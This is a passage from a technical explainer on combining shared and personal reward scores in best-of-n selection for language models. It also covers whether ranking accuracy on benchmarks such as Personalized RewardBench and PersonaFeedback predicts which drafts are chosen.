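| C: vivid explanation that gets the cause wrong | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| D: vague mixture of plan and explanation | 0.6 | 0.4 |

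Selecting by the shared score alone returns draft A, and selecting by the personal score alone returns draft C. Weighting the two scores equally returns B, with an average of 0.70 against 0.63 for C, 0.55 for A and 0.50 for D. B also wins with any weight on the personal score between 0.29 and 0.61. Two other rules return B as well. One removes every draft with a shared score below 0.5 and returns the remaining draft with the highest personal score. The other returns the draft with the highest personal score among those close to the best shared score, for example within 0.2 of it.

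Because B is good in both respects, it hides the differences between the rules. They become visible when the pool doesn't contain it:

| Rule | All four drafts | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | B | C |
| Floor of 0.5 on the shared score | B | D |
| Near-ties within 0.2 | B | A |

Equal weights now return the wrong explanation, because its high personal score makes up for its low shared score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness of weighted sums. In its example, one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the Bradley-Terry scores gives a tie. But if the two judgements are independent, the first response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, and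 the second has only a 45% chance.

They therefore convert each score to log sigmoid(score − reference), where "reference" is the reference response's score, and add the converted scores. This ranks responses by the probability that they are good in every respect. When they trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, it improved more with the converted scores than with the raw ones. But the conversion doesn't guarantee a minimum. If the scores in Tom's example are probabilities, C has a 0.3 × 0.95 = 29% chance of being good in both respects, against 24% for D and 18% for A, so C still wins when B is missing.

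Weighted sums can also miss a good compromise. If B scored 0.55 on both scales, no weight would select it, because either A or C would always have a higher total. The floor of 0.5 would still return B. However, weighted selection maximises the weighted total in every pool, so no other rule can achieve the same average shared score with a higher average personal score. Individual answers can still have low shared scores. With equal weights, uncorrelated normal scores and 16 drafts, one selected answer in 17 has a shared score below that of an average draft, even though the average gain in shared score is 1.25 standard deviations.

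A floor on the shared score does protect each answer, as far as that score is accurate. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that people often make decisions this way, pursuing one goal while requiring the others to be good enough. Its method steers a language model's choice of each word to maximise one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a threshold. In one test, the method maximised helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, and GPT-4 compared its responses, and those of a weighted-sum method, with a baseline's. GPT-4 rated the threshold method's responses at least as helpful as the baseline's more often than the weighted method's, by a margin of 22.3%. The weighted method did better on harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that floors are better. With less weight on harmlessness, the weighted method might have done just as well. Raising the threshold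 made responses less helpful, while the gain in harmlessness levelled off.

The weakness of a floor is that the shared score no longer counts once a draft has passed. In the pool without B, the rule prefers D to A, giving up 0.3 in the shared score for 0.2 in the personal one. A soft floor avoids this. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, replace a score r with

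- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above a threshold τ, so that further improvements count for less and less
- β × (r − τ) if r is below it, where β sets the penalty

They used β = 2 on the harmlessness score when training a small model, and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. Excluding ties, the new model's responses were judged more harmless in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%, with a larger language model as the judge. Without the extra penalty for low scores, the model became much less helpful because it often avoided answering the question. In Tom's pool without B, adding the personal score to the converted shared score with τ = 0.5 and β = 2 gives 0.55 for C and 0.54 for A. With β = 3, C drops to 0.35 and A scores higher. The penalty therefore has to be large compared with the range of personal scores.

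Personal choice among near-ties comes closest to the shared-selection reading, because the chosen answer's shared score can fall below the best by no more than the tolerance. The tolerance also limits how many drafts are left to choose from. In a pool of 16 with normally distributed scores, the four best shared scores average 1.77, 1.28, 0.99 and 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. A tolerance of half a standard deviation typically leaves about two drafts, and a tolerance of one leaves about four. If the shared reward model badly overrates one draft, the others may all fall outside the tolerance, and Tom would get that draft however poorly it suits him.

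### When no draft is good enough

Weighted sums and near-tie rules return a draft even when the whole pool is bad. A floor can reject every draft, but an ordinary reward model provides no obvious place to put it, because its training data records only which of two responses was better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting people reject both. Their reward model treats rejection as another option with a fixed score of 0, so the probability of choosing response i is

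exp(r_i) / (1 + sum of exp(r_j) over the responses)

where the 1 stands for rejection. A response with a positive score is one that people would choose over rejection more than half the time. Zero has this meaning for every prompt, although people may be stricter about a factual question than about a poem.

A threshold of 0 becomes easier to pass by luck as the pool grows. In Rho and Lee's test, false acceptances, where an unacceptable response won with a positive score, rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32. They therefore raise the threshold as n grows, setting it from scores on prompts for which the language model rarely writes anything acceptable. Suppose 90% of drafts for such prompts score below 0, so a single draft passes 10% of the time. With 16 drafts and the same threshold, at least one passes 81% of the time. Bringing this back to 10% requires a threshold at the 99.3rd percentile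 of the scores, since 0.993^16 ≈ 0.9.

With up to two batches of 16 drafts, the higher thresholds reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63. Rho and Lee present this as a 70% reduction in reliability failures, but their published counts also show that rejected answers rose from 251 to 884 out of 2,000, and 548 of the 884 were acceptable. The test was also very different from a real product, because a model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier labelled the continuations as acceptable or not.

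In personal selection, what the system should do with a bad pool of drafts depends on which score is low. If several drafts are sound but none suits Tom, the system can return the one with the best shared score. If none is sound, a good personal fit doesn't help, and the system should draw more drafts, ask a question, admit that it has no good answer, or pass the request to a person. Tom's rejections would be poor training data for this decision, because he might reject a sound plan for explaining nothing. It would be better to ask him separately whether an answer is wrong and whether he dislikes it.

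### Putting the scores on a common scale

Doubling every personal score in Tom's example doesn't change his ranking of the drafts, but it changes the equal-weights choice from B to C. The floor and near-tie rules still return B because they use only the order of the personal scores. They depend instead on the scale of the shared score. Raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a floor of 0.5 might pass every draft for one prompt and none for the next. The near-tie rule avoids this because it uses only the differences between the drafts' shared scores.

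One solution is to standardise each score within the pool, as Ma and colleagues do with the targets for their ranker. This makes weights comparable between prompts but can magnify noise. If all 16 drafts are equally helpful and their shared scores differ only by small random amounts, standardising makes these differences count as much as real differences in personal fit. Dividing by a typical standard deviation from many pools avoids this. A minimum set on a standardised score is also only relative, because some drafts are above average even in a terrible pool.

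Another solution is to measure each draft against a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use a canned reply such as "I can't answer that". This wouldn't work for helpfulness, so they instead estimate the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses. Unlike the canned reply, this is again a relative standard, because if the model writes only bad answers to a question, the answer at the 85th percentile is bad too.

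An absolute floor therefore needs labelled examples. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* divides harmlessness scores into six ranges and has GPT-4 judge the responses in each. More than 90% of responses that scored −12 or higher were harmless, which makes −12 a candidate for the threshold. But up to one in ten responses above that threshold could still be harmful, and a personal reward model may favour the harmful ones. For best-of-n, the labelled examples should include drafts that the personal reward model selected as well as random ones.

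Poddar and colleagues found that personal scores also differ in scale between users. A wider scale does not always mean that a user cares more. Liu and colleagues describe models in which the probability of preferring response a to response b is sigmoid(β × (r(a) − r(b))), where β measures how consistently a person chooses. If Mara has a β of 3 and Tom a β of 1, a separate reward model for each will spread Mara's scores three times as widely as Tom's, even if they care equally. Rescaling both users' scores to the same spread removes this difference, but it gives a score fitted to Tom's less consistent choices as much influence as a more reliable one. If the developer can estimate each score's correlation with the user's real ratings, multiplying the standardised score by that correlation gives less reliable scores less influence.

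### What the shared standard should contain

All these rules assume that the shared score measures something every user should get, but it also reflects majority taste. Liu and colleagues warn that a single reward for everyone can systematically favour majority groups or dominant values. A floor on that reward can then undo the personalisation. In the college example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the pooled score penalises mentions of the Pell Grant, so a strict floor could exclude responses that mention it, even for a student whose profile shows that she needs it.

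The Bradley-Terry model shows why raising or lowering the floor doesn't solve this. The difference between two scores depends only on how many people prefer one response to the other:

| Difference between two responses | Prefer the first | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| A plan instead of an equally good explanation | 60% | 0.41 |
| A style that 90% of people like | 90% | 2.20 |
| No obvious error | 95% | 2.94 |
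| No subtle error, where one person in five notices the error and the rest choose at random | 60% | 0.41 |

A near-tie rule with a tolerance of 1 keeps Tom's explanation and excludes the obvious error, but it also excludes the style that only 10% of people like and admits the subtle error. A tolerance of 2.5 would admit that style, along with more serious errors. Because the training data doesn't distinguish taste from error, no tolerance can separate them.

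Using the shared score as a floor can still be justified. If Tom doesn't get an explanation, he can ask for one, but he may never discover that an explanation he enjoyed was wrong. The argument is weaker for people with unusual tastes, who would have to ask again nearly every time. It also assumes that the shared score is a good guide to safety, which is uncertain. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences can make language models worse in some respects, such as stereotyping and privacy.

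A better approach is to separate binding criteria, which should apply to everyone, from matters of taste. A criterion should be binding if a user who knew all the facts would still want the system to apply it. Tom may love a vivid explanation until he learns that it gets the cause wrong. By this test, factual accuracy, relevance to the question and essential safety information are binding, while length, format, tone and depth are matters of taste. Criteria that protect other people must be binding even when the user would be happy without them.

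It is sometimes hard to separate personal preferences from the shared standard. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores personalisation separately, from −5 to 5 points, and its rubric also deducts 3 to 4 points for factual errors and 3 for long digressions that show off a personality. These rules separate the two well, but the rubric also deducts 2 to 3 points if an answer is so brief that it is incomplete, and what counts as complete depends on the reader. Mara's five-line plan might lose points for leaving out an explanation that she doesn't want. A rubric for her should require the doctor's warning and otherwise let her preferences decide the length. Caveats are similarly hard to classify, since some prevent harm and others only irritate the reader.

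Each binding criterion, once written down, can have its own check and minimum score. For mathematics and programming, software can often verify the answer, although Liu and colleagues note that such checks capture only a narrow kind of quality. Other criteria need a trained classifier or a language model prompted with a specific question, such as whether the draft tells the user when to see a doctor. These checks sometimes reject good drafts and pass bad ones. If three checks each wrongly reject 10% of good drafts, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 27% of good drafts. If a safety check misses 10% of unsafe drafts and the pool contains four unsafe drafts, at least one passes 34% of the time, and the personal reward model may well select it.

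Majority taste is still a useful guide for users who have given little feedback, so the weight on the personal score can start low and rise as they make more choices. The floors on accuracy, relevance and safety should stay fixed.

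## Choosing between reward models: what ranking accuracy predicts

A developer who needs a reward model for Tom will find many candidates, most of which have ranking accuracy as their main published result. Ranking accuracy is easy to measure because it requires only labelled pairs and no new drafts. But the developer wants to know which candidate will pick the best of 16 drafts, and a reward model with higher ranking accuracy doesn't always pick better drafts.

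### From pairs to pools

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, meaning no other reward model would pick better responses on average from the same drafts. This is because a reward model that orders every pair correctly also orders the whole pool correctly, so its top draft is the best one. "Best" is defined by a single ground truth. If that ground truth is Tom's taste, a perfectly accurate reward model will return the draft he likes most, even if that draft gets the cause of his knee pain wrong.

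The theorem implies little about imperfect reward models, because accuracy measures how many errors occur, but not where. In the earlier example, a reward model that overrates one draft in 100 returned an overrated draft for 47% of requests when choosing among 64. If it orders everything else correctly, its accuracy is still 98%, since only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one overrated draft.

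Best-of-n sampling returns only the top-ranked draft, so errors further down the ranking don't affect the output. A reward model that always puts the best of 16 drafts first and the other 15 in reverse order gets only 15 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 12.5%, but still returns the best draft every time.

Both examples are extreme. If errors are spread evenly, accuracy does predict selection. When the reward model's scores and Tom's ratings are jointly normal with correlation ρ, its accuracy on random pairs from the pool is

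1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Since the expected gain from selection is ρ times the headroom, each level of accuracy then corresponds to a share of the headroom:

| Ranking accuracy on pairs from the pool | Share of headroom captured |
|---|---|
| 55% | 16% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 65% | 45% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

Going from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the gain, so in this ideal case even small differences in accuracy would be worth paying for.

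The formula requires pairs from the pool itself, while benchmark pairs usually come from other language models. Razin and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of public response pairs and pairs written by the small language model they wanted to improve. They then measured accuracy on both kinds of pair, treating the scores of another reward model as the truth:

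| Training pairs from the language model | Accuracy on public pairs | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The two columns rank the reward models in nearly opposite order. A developer who chose by the public pairs would pick the model that is worst at ranking the drafts it will be used on. By the formula above, that model would capture 27% of the headroom, while the model that ranks last on the public pairs would capture 48%.

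Razin and colleagues used these reward models for reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n, and in reinforcement learning the gaps between scores also matter. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores lay close together improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that is poor for training may still be excellent for selecting responses.

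A benchmark can come closer to best-of-n by having the model pick the best of several responses. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, tested 19 models this way, using prompts from real users and labels from GPT-4. A model passes a list only if it ranks the winning response above every losing one. The models averaged 75% on pairs and 57% on lists for helpfulness, and 69% and 51% for harmlessness.

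Scores should be lower when a model has to get several comparisons right, but the order of the models also changed. On harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4 points higher than a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on pairs but 4 points lower on lists.

Zhou and colleagues then let reward models choose among five drafts and evaluated the chosen drafts on outside benchmarks. The list scores generally predicted these results better than the pair scores did, and RewardBench predicted them poorly. The reward models date from 2024 and had no information about users, but the advantage of list scores does not seem specific to general preferences.

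### What Personalized RewardBench measures

Ma and colleagues built *Personalized RewardBench* to predict how well a reward model will serve individual users. It contains 2,830 pairs, each from a different user: 767 on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and 1,074 on society. The questions come from the LaMP-QA dataset, where each question has a rubric of about five points that the user wants the answer to cover.

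Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to cover the rubric and one to avoid it. In one example, the rubric includes communication with the user's supervisor, so the preferred response suggests how to raise the problem with them, while the rejected one gives narrowly technical advice. Five annotators checked the responses, and Ma and colleagues rewrote at least one response in 156 pairs after the first round and in 26 after the second.

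Gemini 3 Flash itself was the most accurate model, at 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. The paper's headline figure of 75.94% is therefore Gemini's result on lifestyle alone, its best domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.5% over the three domains and GPT-5.1 averaged 67.7%. When Gemini was given the true rubric, its accuracy rose to 97.8–99.1%.

Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models perform poorly at personalisation. However, the general models in this comparison were given only the question and the two responses. Without information about the user, they had no way to personalise, so it is surprising that they did so well.

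Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and what most people want. For example, talking to one's supervisor is sensible advice for nearly anyone with a problem at work. The slightly lower general quality of the rejected responses probably contributes too. Ma and colleagues' annotators rated them less helpful by 0.4 points out of 5 for lifestyle, 0.5 for arts and 0.7 for society, although the paper describes the two responses in each pair as equal in general quality.

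These gaps are small next to the 3.4-point gap on the personal rubric, and some annotators may have found a response less helpful because it ignored what the user wanted. But a reward model that only recognises general quality could still use these gaps to help rank the pairs, so the pairs don't fully separate personal taste from general quality.

Style also helps predict which response is preferred. A simple classifier, given only how often each response used 150 common function words such as "the" and "of", picked the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out stylistic shortcuts, but on arts the classifier scored 65.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 65.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.1 because the classifier was trained on pairs from the benchmark. Ma and colleagues have better support for their view from another test, in which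 paraphrasing all the responses changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

The 98% to 99% accuracy with rubrics shows that the labels are consistent. Gemini wrote the responses to cover or avoid these rubrics, so they are easy to tell apart when the rubric is given. Working out the rubric from the user's history is a separate task that this result doesn't test, so it may not be possible to close the whole gap of more than 20 points.

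Ma and colleagues tried to use that history by retrieving ten of the user's past posts and adding them to the general reward models' input, but this lowered accuracy. They suggest that the models had never seen such material in training and couldn't connect past interests with the present question. They then trained a separate language model to infer a likely rubric from the question and the history. When this rubric replaced the raw posts, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without user information. This supports designs like P-GenRM, which write out the user's criteria before scoring.

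Adding a written persona to fine-tuned personal reward models improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The highest average accuracy, 70.4%, came from a plain 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without the persona. Two of the five methods received some user context even without the persona, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a written persona rather than the effect of having any information about the user.

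### Does it predict the best of 16?

Ma and colleagues claim that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will perform in use. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, write 16 drafts for each question. Each of six general reward models picked one draft per question, and a larger Qwen model scored how well the chosen draft met the user's rubric, from 0 to 1. Without selection, the average score was about 0.14.

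| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Rank | Rubric score of the chosen draft | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 0.187 | 5 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 0.190 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 0.189 | 4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 0.179 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 0.219 | 2 |

The least accurate reward model came second. On arts questions, it ranked only 48.5% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, but the drafts it chose scored higher than those chosen by any other model.

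Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The squared differences between the ranks in the table add up to 26, so the correlation is

1 − 6 × 26 / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 156/210 ≈ 0.257

Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.257 across six models. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ordering the models at random would give 0.257 or more about a third of the time (237 of the 720 possible orders).

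Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with confidence intervals. They measure each accuracy on about 1,000 pairs per domain, so it is precise to about 3 points. But more pairs per model can't make up for having only six models, and three of them have average accuracies within about one point of each other.

The accuracies also vary within the paper. For the paraphrasing test, Ma and colleagues report a second set for the same six models on the original responses, and some differ a lot from the first. Skywork V2 8B, for example, scores 62.0% instead of 68.5%. With the second set, the correlation is higher, at 0.43, but still far from significant.

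The paper also reports a normalised discounted cumulative gain of 0.918, out of a maximum of 1. This measure gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. Any order of the six models that correctly puts InternLM2 7B first scores at least 0.90, even with the other five reversed. The 0.918 therefore mostly reflects that the benchmark identified the best model, which a random order would do one time in six.

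Two older sets of pairs, based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, had a correlation of 0.086 with the same results. Ma and colleagues call their own benchmark's correlation significantly higher, but no test on six models could support this. The data also don't show that the benchmark is useless. The correlation is 0.7 without InternLM2 1.8B, so that one model accounts for most of the disagreement.

The relationship may be weak because the benchmark pairs come from Gemini 3 Flash and the drafts from a model with half a billion parameters. On the judge's scale, the responses that Gemini wrote to avoid the rubric averaged 0.39, well above the 0.23 for the best selected drafts. The reward models therefore had to choose among much worse texts than those in the benchmark. A reward model that recognises complete, on-topic answers could do well on these drafts without being able to tell two polished answers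 apart. Length may also have contributed, since a longer draft is more likely to mention something in the rubric.

None of the six reward models received a profile, so the experiment compares shared reward models with each other and offers only limited evidence about personal selection. Selecting with a shared reward model was enough to raise the average rubric score from 0.14 to between 0.18 and 0.23. Some of the improvement that seems to come from a personal reward model may therefore be available without one.

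The judge also scored drafts only against the rubric, so a draft that covered the user's concerns with false statements could score well. We therefore can't tell from the results whether general helpfulness rose or fell. Ma and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of benchmark pairs, but humans rated the two responses in each pair very far apart, and it is much harder to tell a draft scoring 0.19 from one scoring 0.22.

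### Judging with a written persona

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids one of these problems by giving every model a description of the user. The benchmark has 8,298 pairs of responses for 200 invented people, whose descriptions cover details such as occupation, personality and habits. Nine human evaluators chose the response that suited the person better and was more helpful, and the majority decided. About half of the questions are specific to the person, and the rest are open-ended ones that anyone might ask.

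The best reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.1% on user-specific questions and 82.3% on general ones. The chat models' scores were also lower on the user-specific questions, by about as much. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 77.2% and 83.2%, only about a point higher than the best reward model on each kind. Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalised questions, but these questions seem to be harder for both reward models and chat models.

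Some smaller reward models did worse on user-specific questions. ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 72.9% on general questions to 57.9% on user-specific ones. On the easiest user-specific pairs, where one response clearly fits the person and the other is generic or unsuitable, it scored 54.2%, barely better than guessing. A developer who chose ArmoRM for its general accuracy would get a model that ranks responses poorly for personal fit, even with the persona in its input.

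Averaging accuracy over all difficulty levels can lead to choosing the wrong judge for best-of-n. On the easy user-specific pairs, the 70-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than GPT-4.1 (85.2% against 90.6%). On the hard ones, where the human evaluators agreed only moderately, it was slightly more accurate (70.2% against 69.1%). Sixteen drafts from one language model are more likely to resemble the hard pairs, because they all answer the same prompt and none was written to be generic.

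PersonaFeedback's evaluators judged on behalf of invented people, and they combined fit and helpfulness in a single choice. High accuracy on the benchmark shows that a model's rankings match outsiders' judgments of what a described person should like, but not that they match what a real user wants.

### From accuracy to generated text

The most sceptical evidence comes from Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They compared about ten reward models, including VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe, and asked whether the more accurate ones led to better text. They didn't use best-of-n, which they considered too slow for personalised products. Instead, they used token-level guidance, a kind of token-level steering that chooses, from the language model's likeliest next tokens, the one with the highest value of

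log probability of the token + λ × reward for the text so far

Rezk and colleagues introduce an intermediate measure, policy accuracy. They add up the combined score over all the tokens of each response and check whether the response the user preferred gets the higher total. If a reward model is accurate but policy accuracy is low, the combined score isn't preserving the reward model's ability to rank responses correctly.

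On the TL;DR summaries, the two measures were only weakly related. Kendall's τ was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 with two larger ones. τ is the share of pairs of methods that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.08 means that the measures agreed on which of two methods was better about 54% of the time.

LoRe had 82.6% ranking accuracy and 81% policy accuracy, clearly above the shared reward model's 73.7% and roughly 60%. A simple method with a small network for each user had 77.8% ranking accuracy but only 53% policy accuracy, lower than the 62% to 65% for the language model without any reward.

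With only eight methods in one comparison and six in the other, neither result settles whether accuracy is useful. Part of the disagreement may also come from how Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy. The guided score is a sum over tokens, and log probabilities are negative, so a longer response tends to get a lower total whatever its quality. They divide by length when they score responses with the language model without a reward. Best-of-n with reward scores alone has no such sum, so this source of disagreement does not apply to it.

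On PRISM, the shared reward model had the highest ranking accuracy, at 77.9%, while the personal ones ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. These figures use one comparison from each of 139 new users, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. On the full set of comparisons from new users, the shared model scored 64.5% and the best personal one, PReF, scored 62.7%. Its lead is smaller here, but still consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that several personal methods do worse than a shared model on PRISM.

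Rezk and colleagues stress that VPL had the best policy accuracy on PRISM even though its ranking accuracy was 9.5 points below the shared model's. With 139 comparisons, the two models' policy accuracies look more like a tie. VPL scored between 63.8% and 66.4%, depending on the language model, and the shared model scored 64.5% with every language model.

Published accuracies for personalised reward models are hard to compare. PReF's published PRISM results used choices simulated by GPT-4o mini, with exactly 50 simulated users for every pair of responses. In the real data, users had their own conversations and rarely judged the same pair. LoRe's released code did not reproduce its published PRISM results. A developer who picked a method based on its original paper could therefore be relying on accuracy measured on much easier data.

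### Titles that the users wrote themselves

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to judge the generated text itself. Each user is a researcher, and each request is to write a title for one of their abstracts. The preferred response in each pair is the researcher's real title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. They used ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, to measure how close a generated title was to the real one. The table gives results for new users, with titles written by a 7-billion-parameter language model. The last column is the share of cases in which the reward model scored the title it had guided higher than an unguided one.

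| Method | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Self-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information or guidance | – | 45.5 | – |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| LoRe with alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 | 96.3% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 | 48.4% |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 | – |
| Retrieved past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

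The shared reward model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe at ranking pairs, but the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones. PReF ranked pairs about as well as a coin flip, yet its titles scored only 0.2 points lower. The second version of LoRe matched the shared model's accuracy but led to worse titles than no guidance, although its results varied widely between training runs. Across all the reward models, the correlation between ranking accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.15 depending on the language model.

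Rezk and colleagues see this as a complete separation between ranking and writing, but part of it may be because the reward had too little weight to change the titles much. The ROUGE-1 scores of the shared model and LoRe were within 0.03 points of each other with all four language models tested, which suggests that the two methods produced almost the same titles. If the reward did have too little weight, the small gain over the unguided model came from something all the guided methods shared, such as always taking the highest-scoring token, as probably happened with the tweets in Ma, Zhang and Zhao's *Rethinking Personalized Generation*.

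The pairs are also an odd test of preference, because a reward model can get many of them right by recognising which title belongs to the abstract, without knowing anything about the author's taste. This would explain why a model without user information reached 85%. It would also explain why accuracy didn't help, because a language model that has just read the abstract will rarely propose the title of a different paper. As with *Personalized RewardBench*, the differences within the pairs are unlike the differences among the generated texts.

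### Self-judged win rates

The win rates in the last column are the study's clearest warning against evaluating a reward model by its own scores. By those scores, the shared reward model improved 99.9% of the titles, but ROUGE-1 rose by half a point. The second version of LoRe had a win rate of 96.3%, although its titles were on average further from the real ones. GenARM, a shared reward model designed for token-level guidance, had a win rate of 99.8% but a ROUGE-1 of 45.2, slightly below the unguided 45.5.

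Most personal reward models gave much lower rates, between 48% and 74%. This doesn't make them more trustworthy, because a low rate may just mean that the reward had little influence on the text, or that token-level guidance failed to raise the score of the finished response.

The same mistake is even easier to make with best-of-n. If the reward model that picks the best of 16 responses also compares it with a single random sample, the pick will win about 94% of the time, however good or bad the reward model is. Using another reward model as the judge helps only if the two don't share errors. If both reward length, for example, the judge will also favour the longer responses that the first model picked.

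### What carries over to best-of-n

Token-level guidance requires a reward model to score a text after every token, including fragments that end mid-sentence, but most reward models are trained on complete responses. Best-of-n only requires scoring complete responses, as in training. The weak link between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy is therefore probably stronger evidence against token-level guidance than against best-of-n. Rezk and colleagues argue that scoring partial text is not the whole problem, because GenARM, which was designed to score single tokens, did no better. But GenARM doesn't use any information about the user, so their evidence comes from one model shared by all users.

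The accuracies on PRISM apply directly to best-of-n sampling, because measuring them involved no text generation. The circularity of self-judged win rates is also a problem there. The finding that accuracy doesn't predict text quality may or may not apply. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, the personal reward model was both more accurate than the shared one and better at picking drafts. The experiment compared only two models, but it tested selection directly.

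Rezk and colleagues' reason for leaving out best-of-n is also less convincing for titles than for long answers. Titles are very short, and in Ma, Zhang and Zhao's timings, 64 short drafts took less than a second.

### Examples in the prompt as a rival

Rezk and colleagues got the best results in the table without a reward model, by retrieving eight of the researcher's past examples that resembled the new abstract and putting them in the prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised ROUGE-1 from 45.5 to 48.9, about seven times the gain from the best reward guidance. They recommend this method over personal reward models for language models with at least 3 billion parameters.

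The advantage of retrieved examples grew with the size of the language model. In a model with half a billion parameters, examples lowered ROUGE-1 slightly, from 40.3 to 40.0, while guidance by LoRe raised it to 41.4. At 1.5 billion parameters, examples barely helped and guidance still scored higher. Most current products use far larger models than these.

However, measuring word overlap favours this method. Researchers write about the same subjects for years, so the titles of their similar papers probably share words with the new title. Even random examples from the same person show the model roughly how long a title should be and whether to use a colon. Examples from other researchers in the same field might give some of the same benefit, and swapping them in would show how much of the gain is personal.

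Tao and colleagues report a less encouraging result for retrieval. Retrieved memories about a person did not help models choose the response that suited that person better, while an explicit persona raised accuracy considerably. The tasks differ, since a past title is a direct sample of what the user wants, whereas a memory about someone's hobbies has to be interpreted. Past explanations that Tom liked would be more like the past titles.

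Examples in the prompt are an alternative to best-of-n that needs no training and only one draft, although they make the prompt longer. If they already make every draft in the pool suit Tom, a personal reward model can add less, which may be why Ma, Zhang and Zhao's profile swap changed so little. A personal reward model is therefore worth using only if it improves on a shared one that chooses from equally well-prompted drafts.

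A developer can compare several candidate reward models on this task without much extra work, because they can all score the same logged drafts. The judge only has to compare drafts when the models pick different ones. If two models pick the same draft for 120 of 300 requests, the judge has 180 pairs to compare. Each pair contains the two models' top-ranked drafts. These comparisons decide what Tom sees, and ordinary benchmarks mostly leave them out.

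## Designing and reporting a test of both personal fit and general helpfulness

A test of personal selection needs two different judges to compare each pair of drafts, one for personal fit and the other for general helpfulness. It also needs several arms (ways of producing the answer) to show where any gain comes from.

### Five arms and a profile swap

Suppose 120 users each bring ten questions that the reward models have never seen. For each question, the developer draws a pool of 16 drafts without the profile in the prompt, and compares five arms and a control:

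| Arm | Answer the user sees | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | One draft at the product's normal settings | – | – |
| Random pick | Any draft from the pool | One sample | The effect of the pool's settings |
| Shared best-of-16 | The shared reward model's pick | Random pick | What selection adds without knowing the user |
| Personal best-of-16 | The user-conditioned reward model's pick | Shared best-of-16 | What switching reward models adds |
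| Profile in the prompt | One draft written with the profile | One sample | What the profile adds without selection |
| Profile swap (control) | The user-conditioned model's pick, using another user's profile | Personal best-of-16 | What the user's own information adds |

The random pick is just a single sample, but it is useful as a separate arm if the pool uses a higher temperature than the product normally does. The drafts may then be worse on average, and without the random pick that loss would look like an effect of selection.

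If the product already puts the user's profile in the prompt, the developer should also include it when sampling the n candidates, and keep a single response sampled without the profile as a baseline.

Swapping one user's profile for another's isolates the effect of the profile, because nothing else about the reward model changes. If Tom likes the answers chosen with Mara's profile as much as those chosen with his own, the gain isn't personal. Comparing personal with shared selection doesn't isolate this effect, because the two reward models may also differ in size or training data.

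With 90 Maras and 10 Toms, a random swap partner has different tastes only 18% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would make the same choices for most users after the swap. A better partner is one whose past choices conflict with the user's and who has made a similar number of choices. The report should also include how often the swap changed the selected draft.

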